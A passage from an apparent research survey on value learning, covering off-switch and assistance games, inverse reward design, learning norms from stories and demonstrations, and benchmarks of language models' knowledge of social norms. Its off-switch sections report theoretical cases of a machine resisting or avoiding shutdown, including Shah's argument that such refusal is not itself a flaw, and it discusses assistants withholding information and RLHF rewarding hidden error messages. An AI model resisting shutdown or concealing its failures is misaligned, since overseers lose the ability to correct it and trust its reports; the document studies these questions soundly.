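Later work relaxed several of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human with limited rationality and prove again that the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking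 to tasks with many steps. In its one-step version, the machine's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect, so deference can also come from sources other than built-in uncertainty about the goal.

### When the machine stops deferring

The condition e < 1 − p becomes harder to meet as the robot learns. Once it is 99.9 per cent sure that an action is good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions.

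The robot can also have a reason to resist earlier if it expects to learn more about the goal. Suppose the human in the example above errs 10 per cent of the time, so deferring yields 7. If the robot can disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good and then decide, it gets 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the goal.

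Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the objection in an article on *updated deference*. The hope is that a machine will accept shutdown because people know something about its true goal that it doesn't. Yudkowsky argues that the machine would do better to learn the goal by observing people and then pursue it without them. A sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and might avoid shutdown from the start.

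Yudkowsky argues that designing a machine to expect never to finish learning doesn't work either. If the machine believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer to them. If no evidence could settle some of its doubt, it will average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal.

This matters because uncertainty does not guarantee that the machine ends up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but their answers won't lead it to give up on paperclips.

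Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out a case in which the error is a single wrong sign. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, the programmers have mistakenly entered 2 + 52θ, which makes the risky action look better whatever θ is. The faulty machine then takes the risky action regardless of what the human tells it. In 5 per cent of all cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. The other cases cannot make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human should expect to lose overall.

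Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty machine calculates that it gains nothing by stopping. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average score of 0.9. But the losses return in another version of the game, where the machine can take a route on which the switch is unavailable. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to check rigorously and that still works when the rest of the system has serious errors.

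Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 attempt to learn people's biases from data, accepts that an assistant may refuse to let people switch it off, but does not consider this a flaw in itself. Shah compares the assistant to parents who care about their toddler but do not grant its wish when it is in a rage and wants them dead. Shah argues that an assistant with the right model of people would take its time to learn what they want. Because it would have billions of years ahead of it, the assistant could reasonably spend a thousand years learning one fact about human values if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the future.

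Shah also concedes that nobody knows how to specify the right model, and that a slightly wrong one might lead to disaster. Yudkowsky accepts that a reliable way of learning the right goal would solve most of the problem. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about how much to rely on the model. Carey's argument seems decisive here, because people need an off switch most when something in the machine is wrong, which is when the theorem's assumptions are least likely to hold. Skalse and Abate's results on IRL add to the worry by showing that very small modelling errors can have large effects in the worst case.

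### Stated goals as evidence

A machine can also be unsure about a goal that someone has written down for it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The function favours short routes and keeps the robot off the grass where possible. Alice never thinks about lava, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive through any lava it meets.

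The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the settings they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that the robot would earn, on average, by pursuing the stated reward in those settings, and β measures the designer's skill. This is the noisily rational formula again, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward. The settings Alice considered had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava fits her choice as well as one that doesn't. The robot therefore remains unsure about lava, even though it has learned a good deal about grass.

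Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to crossing the lava being worth +5 or −5. The average is 0, so if it maximises average reward, it will cross when that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions, which here means treating the lava as −5. In simulations, this robot entered lava substantially less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when its sensors had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

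This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even valuable things such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be important. They also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features the robot could detect. The method cannot find the true reward function if no function on the robot's list is close to it. Carey found much the same weakness in assistance games.

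### People who are still learning what they like

In the models so far, the human knows what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still finding out, such as someone trying different ways to arrange a desk. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown odds. In the assistive version, the person suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees whether it pays. Chan and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall compared with playing the best machine every time.

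Chan and colleagues found that people who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. For example, a player who stays with a slot machine after a win and switches at random after a loss does badly alone, because they keep abandoning the best machine. But if the player suggests machines to a robot, the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last play paid, then use that record to plan which machine to play. Chan and colleagues proved that such a team can match the best possible solo player. In simulations with four slot machines and 50 rounds, the team had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy they tested.

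A robot that assumes the person already knows their preferences can do harm. If someone tries the best slot machine, loses at first and returns to a familiar one, a robot that always plays their most frequent choice may keep them on the familiar machine permanently. In the simulations, with this kind of assumption, the team did worse than the person alone for four of the five learning strategies. For a person who usually chose the slot machine with the best record so far, a robot with the right model added 2.13 points over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed settled preferences reduced their total by 3.95.

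In another version, the robot chose between playing and letting the person play. The trained robot first tried the slot machines at random so that the person could see how they paid, then watched what the person chose, and finally played the machine the person seemed to prefer. Chan and colleagues tested the robots only with simulated people, who all followed simple rules.

### Assistants that hide information

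The original assistance game also assumes that both players can see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each player sees only part of it, and shows that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the user may still have reason to hide information.

An assistant may hide information from a user to pass on something it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics chips, and only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows about this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can explain the problem directly, it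 no longer needs to hide anything, although Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

An assistant may also hide information to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and the assistant will later need to know whether the user prefers graphics processors. It can make one of the computers look like a graphics machine and see which the user picks. This is a worrying way to treat someone, even for their own benefit. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can state their preferences, though constant questions would be a burden when there are many decisions to make.

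Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary reveals only which is better, so the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0. If the user is noisily rational with a β of 1, they choose correctly 98 per cent of the time and earn 3.93 on average. If the assistant provides the full manual, which also reveals the exact values, the user chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore provide the summary instead of the manual. The difference is small and depends on the formula for human error, but Emmons and colleagues prove that some such case exists for every positive β.

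In other cases, an assistant that shares the user's goals has reason to reveal its failures. Suppose an installation has a 50 per cent chance of success and the assistant can choose whether to record the result. Running an experiment afterwards gives a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a record, the user does best by not running the experiment, for a reward of 0. With a record, the user runs it only after a success, for an average reward of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this incentive to reveal failures with RLHF, which earlier research had shown can reward a system for hiding error messages from the people who rate it.

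### Computing the best policies

Optimal policies are extremely hard to compute in general for games in which two players share a reward but hold different information. The other main result of the 2016 paper is that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner who does not know θ can replace both players. At each step, the planner picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. The robot can then choose its actions using only the current state and its beliefs about θ, without remembering the whole history. The reduction assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance,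 which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called infeasible in reality.

The reduced problem is also hard because there are so many possible rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a cooking example in which each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, so the planner has 64 options at each step. With ten recipes, the planner has 4¹⁰ × 4 options, or more than four million.

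Malik and colleagues avoided searching through the rules by directly calculating, for any plan the robot might follow, which action is best for a human with each goal. The planner then has to search over only the robot's 4 actions, which made exact solutions several orders of magnitude faster to compute. The method also allows for a noisily rational human, whereas the original reduction assumed a perfectly rational one. AssistanceZero, a 2025 algorithm, has since performed well on larger games.

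*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. Searching every pair of policies would be impractical, since even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

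An assistant's policy fixes a response to each human action, which gives the human a menu of action-response pairs to choose from. A new pair adds less value when the menu already has good ones, a form of diminishing returns called submodularity. The algorithms use this property to guarantee, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below that share grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible rate.

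Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a vast class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every game, and an algorithm may do much better in a particular one. Their guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the usual difficulty in value learning is that the machine cannot observe how well it has served the person.

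## Experiments in small simulated worlds with stories and norms

Researchers have proved few theorems about learning from stories or inferring norms. They tested both ideas mainly in small simulated worlds, where they could check every action a program took. The work on stories began with Riedl and Harrison at Georgia Tech, and most of the work on norms came from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts.

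### How Quixote turns stories into rewards

The first test was Pharmacy World, the simulated errand in which an agent can buy medicine or steal it. Harrison and Riedl drew up a plot graph by hand. A plot graph lists the events that can happen in a story and shows which must come before others and which can't occur together. This one allowed 213 versions of the errand. The agent earned up to 10 points for each event that advanced one of these versions, with more points for events that appear in more of them, and lost 1 point for anything else.

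After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank and bought the medicine. When the clinic visit failed, which happened a quarter of the time, the agent tried a doctor's office. If that failed too, it bought a weaker medicine that needed no prescription.

Harrison and Riedl had written these plots themselves and matched the events to the simulated world by hand, so the agent didn't have to understand any language. Their next system, Quixote, did most of this work automatically. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, describe how it works:

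1. People write stories about the same situation. Harrison and Riedl used 60 stories about a bank robbery by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had to write simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns, and to call the robber John and the teller Sally.
2. Quixote groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then works out the orders in which the events can happen. The 60 stories produced about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations on one another.
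3. Quixote compares each event with the name of each action in the simulated world. It represents every word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Adding up the vectors in a sentence gives a vector for the whole sentence. An event matches an action if the average similarity between its sentences and the action's name is above a threshold. Quixote deletes events that match nothing.
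4. It combines the remaining plots into a tree, in which each path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete plot.
5. A reinforcement learning agent practises in the simulated world. An action that moves the agent along a branch earns 2 points multiplied by the similarity score, and any other action costs 1 point.

For example, suppose an event contains three sentences whose similarities to an action are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the action matches the event if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. Performing the action at the right moment earns 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 points.

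The tree also tracks the agent's progress through the plot, so entering the bank earns points only when that is the next event. Without this memory, the agent could keep earning points by walking in and out forever.

### A bank robbery with and without stories

Robbery World, where Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote, has 97 possible actions for John, Sally and the police. A single program chooses all their actions. The robbery ends when John escapes with the money, dies or goes to jail.

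Harrison and Riedl first trained the program without stories. When any ending earned a reward, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When only a successful escape earned a reward, John walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with Sally or the police. Both solutions are efficient, but neither resembles the robberies people had described.

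They then matched the events to the actions by hand, and the characters acted out one of the plots. Finally, Quixote did the matching, with three different thresholds.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Points in the tree | What the characters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Acted out a robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as they did with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Followed a plot on paper, but John showed Sally the gun for no clear reason |

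At 0.8, Quixote found no match for anything the police do, so they disappeared from the plots. At 0.7, it failed to match the police arriving or Sally taking money from the register, but the agent discovered through practice that it needed both. At 0.6, it made false matches. For example, it matched the event "John sees Sally" to an action, although no action in Robbery World corresponds to that event. John could then earn points for many events by showing Sally the gun.

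Quixote met Harrison and Riedl's criterion for success at all three thresholds, because each time the characters' actions corresponded to one of the remaining plots. This criterion is weak because bad matching changes both the plots and what counts as acting them out. Even the odd behaviour at 0.6 passed, although Harrison and Riedl expected most people to find it unnatural. Changing the threshold by 0.1 was enough to turn a sensible robbery into a strange one, and they could tell which threshold worked only by looking at the results.

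The experiment is also better evidence about conventions than about values. The stories described a crime, and the program learned the usual way to commit it. Riedl was careful to make this distinction in a comment quoted in the LessWrong link post *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. He said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories.

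### Goofus and Gallant

The robbery stories didn't label anything as right or wrong. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, used a source that does, *Goofus and Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The team took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They used half of the sentences to train classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

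The best classifier labelled 90.8 per cent of the remaining sentences correctly, while 20 people averaged 81.8 per cent. The classifier had trained on half of the comic, so its higher score doesn't mean that it had better judgement than people. It was built on BERT, an early language model that learns by predicting missing words. The best classifier that didn't use a language model scored 75.4 per cent. Quixote's word vectors also came from a program trained on large amounts of text, so both systems already depended on a small-scale form of pretraining.

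Frazier and colleagues also tried the classifiers on plots from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, and on summaries of science fiction stories. Without further training, the best scores were 74.1 per cent on *Plotto* and 73.1 per cent on science fiction. With some extra training on each, they rose to 83.8 and 87.4 per cent. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) later gave 83 and 85 per cent as the scores without extra training, but in the original results the classifiers reached that level only after extra training.

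The other statistics that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about 74 per cent of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have matched the classifier's score. The classifier had still learned something, since it found just over half of the sentences with the less common label. On science fiction, the more common label covered only about 62 per cent of sentences, so the classifier's score of 73.1 per cent was a real improvement on always giving that label.

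### From classifying behaviour to changing it

A classifier can also supply rewards. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) used one to train a small version of GPT-2. The model read a sentence from a story and wrote the next one. If the classifier labelled the new sentence unacceptable, the training process applied a larger penalty. Earlier researchers had trained GPT-2 with a reward model fitted to people's choices, which Peng and colleagues replaced with the classifier.

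According to human raters, the share of sentences describing unacceptable behaviour fell from 73 to 53 per cent for *Plotto*, from 27 to 18 per cent for science fiction, and from 58 to 23 per cent for a collection of short stories about everyday life. These are relative reductions of 27 to 61 per cent. The largest reduction was for the everyday stories, but Peng and colleagues had collected new labels and trained another classifier for them because the one trained on the comic had not worked well. The *Plotto* and everyday results each come from only 50 test sentences.

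Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic-trained classifier to guide agents in three text-based games. The agents earned a reward for completing a task, and the classifier supplied a separate signal about whether each action was acceptable. The designers could therefore specify the task without also specifying acceptable behavior.

In Playground World, an agent prepared for a sports match and could help its teammates along the way. Agents trained only on the task ignored this option, but in two of the three designs that used the classifier, about 40 per cent of the agents' actions were considerate. In Superhero World, the quickest way to stop a bank robbery was to beat an informant and shoot the robber, and agents trained only on the task learned to do this. In two of the designs that used the classifier, agents almost always took the longer route, which involved doing the informant a favour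 and persuading the robber to surrender.

Clerk World was harder because helping a customer meant losing the reward for stamping a form. Two of the designs multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score. Helping earned no task reward, so the product was zero and these agents almost never helped. The third design left the task reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the actions at each step. Its agents helped much more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score.

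Language was again the weak point. Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 people to describe the actions in their own words, so that the experimenters' wording wouldn't influence the classifier. They kept three descriptions of each action. In Superhero World, two sets of descriptions led to good behaviour, but with the third the classifier mislabelled some actions and the agent mixed good actions with bad ones. On average, the classifier's ratings leaned towards good for annoying one's teammates and towards bad for beating the informant, and they leaned further towards bad for "go south". The games show that a separate signal about norms can change what an agent does, but this classifier was too unreliable to provide a good one.

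### ShopWorld and the case for explicit principles

Preferring not to steal is different from having a rule against it, and Scheutz's group thought the difference mattered. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrated one of the dangers of learning from behaviour with an imaginary shop called ShopWorld. A shopper has $50 and finds a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to them. Buying it gains them 60 − 30 = 30. A thief gains 60 and keeps the trinket's value even if the shop catches them, but then pays a penalty of 100. If the shop catches thieves with probability q, stealing gains

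60 − 100q

on average. This is more than 30 whenever q is below 0.3. If the shop catches one thief in ten, for example, stealing gains 50.

A shopper trained by reinforcement learning will therefore steal when q is low enough, and a machine that uses IRL to learn from such shoppers will learn to steal too. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem. Their particular complaint about IRL was that the machine has no rule about theft that a person could find and change, which makes the mistake hard to correct by talking to the machine.

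They also argued that behaviour is only part of what people judge. If one bystander calls a nurse for someone in pain and another holds the person's hand, the two act differently but follow the same norm. A machine that records only actions would have difficulty recognising this. People also expect an explanation that suits the question. Someone standing in line might say they want a ticket, or that this is how a line works. A machine that has only learned to reproduce the behaviour can't give either reason.

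Arnold and colleagues concluded that machines should store their legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions. A machine could then cite the principle behind an action, and a person could correct that principle, if necessary while the mistake was happening. Explicit principles can also cover things that no one should have to demonstrate, such as not stabbing people, which a robot can't acceptably learn by trial and error.

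A stored principle explains a machine's behavior only if it controls that behavior. Arnold and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid agent that first finds the actions that best satisfy its norms and then chooses the one with the highest reward. They illustrated this with a three-by-three grid that had two goals, one of them forbidden. The forbidden goal was easier to reach, but the agent with the norm went to the other one. They agreed with supporters of inverse reinforcement learning that programmers couldn't write all the necessary norms by hand, so the machine would have to learn many of them.

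### Inferring rules from behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz developed a method for learning norms from demonstrations. They wrote the norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- G p means that p is true now and always will be.
- F p means that p is true now or will be eventually.
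- p U q means that q will become true eventually, and p will be true until then.

The formula G(not p) means that p must never happen. A shop could write its rule against theft as G(not (outside and holding unpaid goods)), which a person can read and change.

The method looks for short formulas that fit the demonstrations much better than they fit random behaviour. It measures fit by violation cost, the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a record for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the formula is "the room is always clean" and a robot finishes cleaning after two steps. Deleting those two steps leaves only steps in which the room is clean, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the violation cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If a robot acting at random would have an average violation cost of 7, the formula scores 1.9 − 7 = −5.1, and lower scores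 are better. The comparison with random behaviour rules out empty formulas, such as "the room is always clean or dirty", which fit all behaviour equally well.

There are too many formulas to check one by one, so Kasenberg and Scheutz used a genetic algorithm. It started with 100 formulas and combined and altered the best ones for 50 generations. They tested it in two tiny worlds. In the first, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of success. When the algorithm used only what happened, it usually returned a rule that no one could satisfy, because the agent almost always failed. When it also used what the agent was trying to do, it returned the correct rule, "always be in the good state", in all 20 searches.

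The second world had a robot vacuum cleaner that followed a rule to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In all 20 searches, the algorithm failed to recover this rule and instead found two simpler ones, that the room should always be clean and that it should always eventually be clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that these may describe the behaviour better, since they are shorter and lead to the same actions. But the result also shows that norm inference shares IRL's problem that different goals can explain the same behaviour.

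The method was also slow. The vacuum cleaner's world has only 77 possible states, but the version that considered the robot's actions took about nine hours. Kasenberg and Scheutz conceded that IRL could represent the goals in both worlds and would probably find them faster. Later researchers narrowed the search. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), for example, considers only formulas built from a set of common templates.

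Real norms also conflict. Arnold and colleagues mention opening a fire hydrant to put out a fire while water is rationed during a drought. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes a system that gives each norm a weight and chooses the policy with the lowest weighted sum of violations. Without discounting, if the fire rule has a weight of 5 and the water rule has a weight of 1, the system will break the water rule for up to five steps to avoid breaking the fire rule for one. A related algorithm estimates the weights from demonstrations, but someone has to supply the norms first.

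### The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a task in which the right action depends on the past. A robot looks after a sick person and should provide care only if the person's most recent signal gave consent. At each step, the person may give consent or withdraw it, each with probability 0.1. The robot can see a signal only at the step when it occurs. Most steps have no signal, and at those steps what the robot sees isn't enough to determine whether it should provide care.

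Standard IRL can't learn this behaviour, because a reward function that depends only on the present situation can always be maximised by a policy that also depends only on the present situation. Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials, each with 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot trained with IRL did the wrong thing between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as if it had chosen by tossing a coin.

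However, they did not show that norm inference could learn the rule. They wrote the rule themselves and gave it to the demonstrator. They explained that norm inference could find the rule in principle, but would take a long time because the formula is complicated. The experiment therefore shows a limitation of IRL, but not that norm inference would have done better.

A second experiment applied norm inference to a demonstrator that followed rewards instead of norms. An agent moved around a four-by-four grid in which each square had a random reward. In many of the 50 trials, the inferred rule led to almost as much reward as the demonstrator earned. This suggests that norm inference can be useful even when there is no norm to find, though the evidence comes only from this small grid.

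Supporters of IRL have a good answer to the first experiment. If the robot's description of the situation included the person's current consent, IRL could learn when to provide care. Kasenberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that designers won't know in advance which facts about the past will matter. Knowing that consent matters, and that only the latest signal counts, is almost the same as knowing the norm. The designers could record everything that has happened, but then the machine would never be in the same situation twice. The machine could instead learn what to remember, as it does in norm inference, where each formula determines which facts about the past it has to track. Kasenberg and colleagues granted that a neural network with a memory might also learn this, but people might not be able to understand what it had stored.

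The reply was stronger in 2018 than it is now. Language models treat the whole conversation as the situation and can respond sensibly to conversations they have never seen, so designers no longer have to plan for the system to remember that someone has withdrawn consent. The argument about readability has weakened much less, because a language model's memory of the conversation doesn't come with a rule that someone can inspect and correct.

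### Learning the rules of a supermarket

Scheutz returned to the argument in 2025 with Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish implicit methods such as IRL, which learn to behave acceptably without representing norms, from explicit methods, which learn the norms themselves. They argue that only explicit methods can recognise a conflict between norms or give a genuine explanation for an action.

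The new method is much simpler than searching through formulas. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a situation, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators take different actions, it treats all of those actions as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

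They tested it in a simulated supermarket with norms such as not shoplifting, not bumping into people and not leaving a cart unattended. In one task, a shopper had to find the baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had to make a choice. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent needed about 1,500 practice runs. The learner also broke no norms. IRL took about 50 hours to learn a reward function for the same task.

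The method can also find more general rules by comparing what changes along different routes. From two complete shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. People can read these rules, which no longer depend on the shopper's exact position.

But many of the simpler "obligations" aren't norms in the usual sense, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge. If every demonstrator turns left at a certain shelf because that is the shortest way, the learner concludes that it must turn left. The perfect record on norms also depends on the strong assumptions that actions always have the expected result and that the demonstrators never break a norm. If the demonstrators were the thieves from ShopWorld, the learner would conclude that taking the trinket without paying was obligatory.

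An action that goes wrong may also put the learner in a situation that no one has demonstrated, where it treats every action as forbidden. Scheutz and Little suggest it could then consult a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to find out whether the situation breaks a norm and how to get out of it.

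## Tests of what language models know about human values

Scheutz and Little suggested consulting a foundation model about unfamiliar situations, and Armstrong suggested using language models as a source of normative assumptions. Both ideas work only if the model contains accurate information about what behaviour people accept. They assume that a model picks up much of this information while it learns to predict text. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking models about human behaviour and comparing the answers with people's.

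### Early benchmarks

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They mostly left out dilemmas that people disagree about. After further training on some of the examples, the best language model averaged 71 per cent on the ordinary test and 48 per cent on a harder one. Random guessing would have averaged about 24 per cent, because some parts gave credit only for getting every question in a related group right.

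A year later, the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online and invited the public to ask it moral questions. Its developers had trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Human raters approved of 92 per cent of Delphi's answers, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-3 without this training. The developers concluded that size alone does not give a language model human values. But users found that they could easily mislead Delphi, and that it would approve of genocide if they added that the genocide made everybody happy.

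Later tests were broader. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Tang and colleagues, bases its 12,383 questions on the school curriculum so that models can be compared with elementary school pupils. Earlier methods did little better than chance on these questions.

All of these tests mark each answer right or wrong. But everyday norms are usually a matter of degree, and people disagree about them, so a result out of 100 is hard to interpret without knowing what an ordinary person would score.

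### Everyday norms in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared how close language models and individual people come to average opinion. It used a survey in which 555 Americans rated behaviour such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The survey combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

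The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 people came as close. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had average errors of 0.76, 0.81 and 0.87, and each came closer than at least 98 per cent of the people. The people could give only whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates made little difference.

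A model can predict a group's average rating more accurately than any member of the group. Suppose five people rate a scenario 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6, and their ratings differ from it by 1.6 points on average. A model that answers 6.7 is off by only 0.7. The person who answered 6 matched the average exactly, but is unlikely to do so on all of the next 49 scenarios.

The comparison also favoured the models, because they were estimating the average while the people were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues argue that the two tasks are similar, because a rating of appropriateness is already a report on what society accepts. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same group, tested this more directly by asking both six models and 320 people to estimate the average. The models were still clearly more accurate than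 the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked to estimate what a whole population thought.

However, people's mistakes differed and largely cancelled out when the researchers averaged their estimates. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates helped very little. In the 2025 study, for example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, while people's average was 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture. Claude and Gemini also estimated too low. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds like a fault, although it is the considerate way to talk during a film. The most accurate estimates in the 2026 study came from combining people's estimates with the models' estimates.

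Strimling and colleagues conclude that a sophisticated model of social norms can emerge from text alone. Their results show that the finished models contain information about social norms, which is what matters for anyone who wants to use it. But the results don't quite show that text alone is enough, because the companies that made these models had also trained them with human feedback.

### Norms in other societies

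In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models knew how norms differ between countries, which the American survey couldn't show. They used ratings of 150 scenarios from 25,422 people in 90 societies, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and asked four models to estimate each society's average for each scenario.

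| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the real ones | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Share of people who were less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the survey, and 0 that the two were unrelated. The models were therefore good at telling which behaviours a given society finds more acceptable, but poor at telling which societies find a given behaviour more acceptable. They also greatly understated the differences between societies.

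Both studies tested GPT-5. It was more accurate than 99 per cent of the Americans but only 55 per cent of people in the average society, and just 5 per cent in one society. Part of the drop occurred because the models tended to rate everything as less acceptable than people did, which has little to do with how well they can tell cultures apart.

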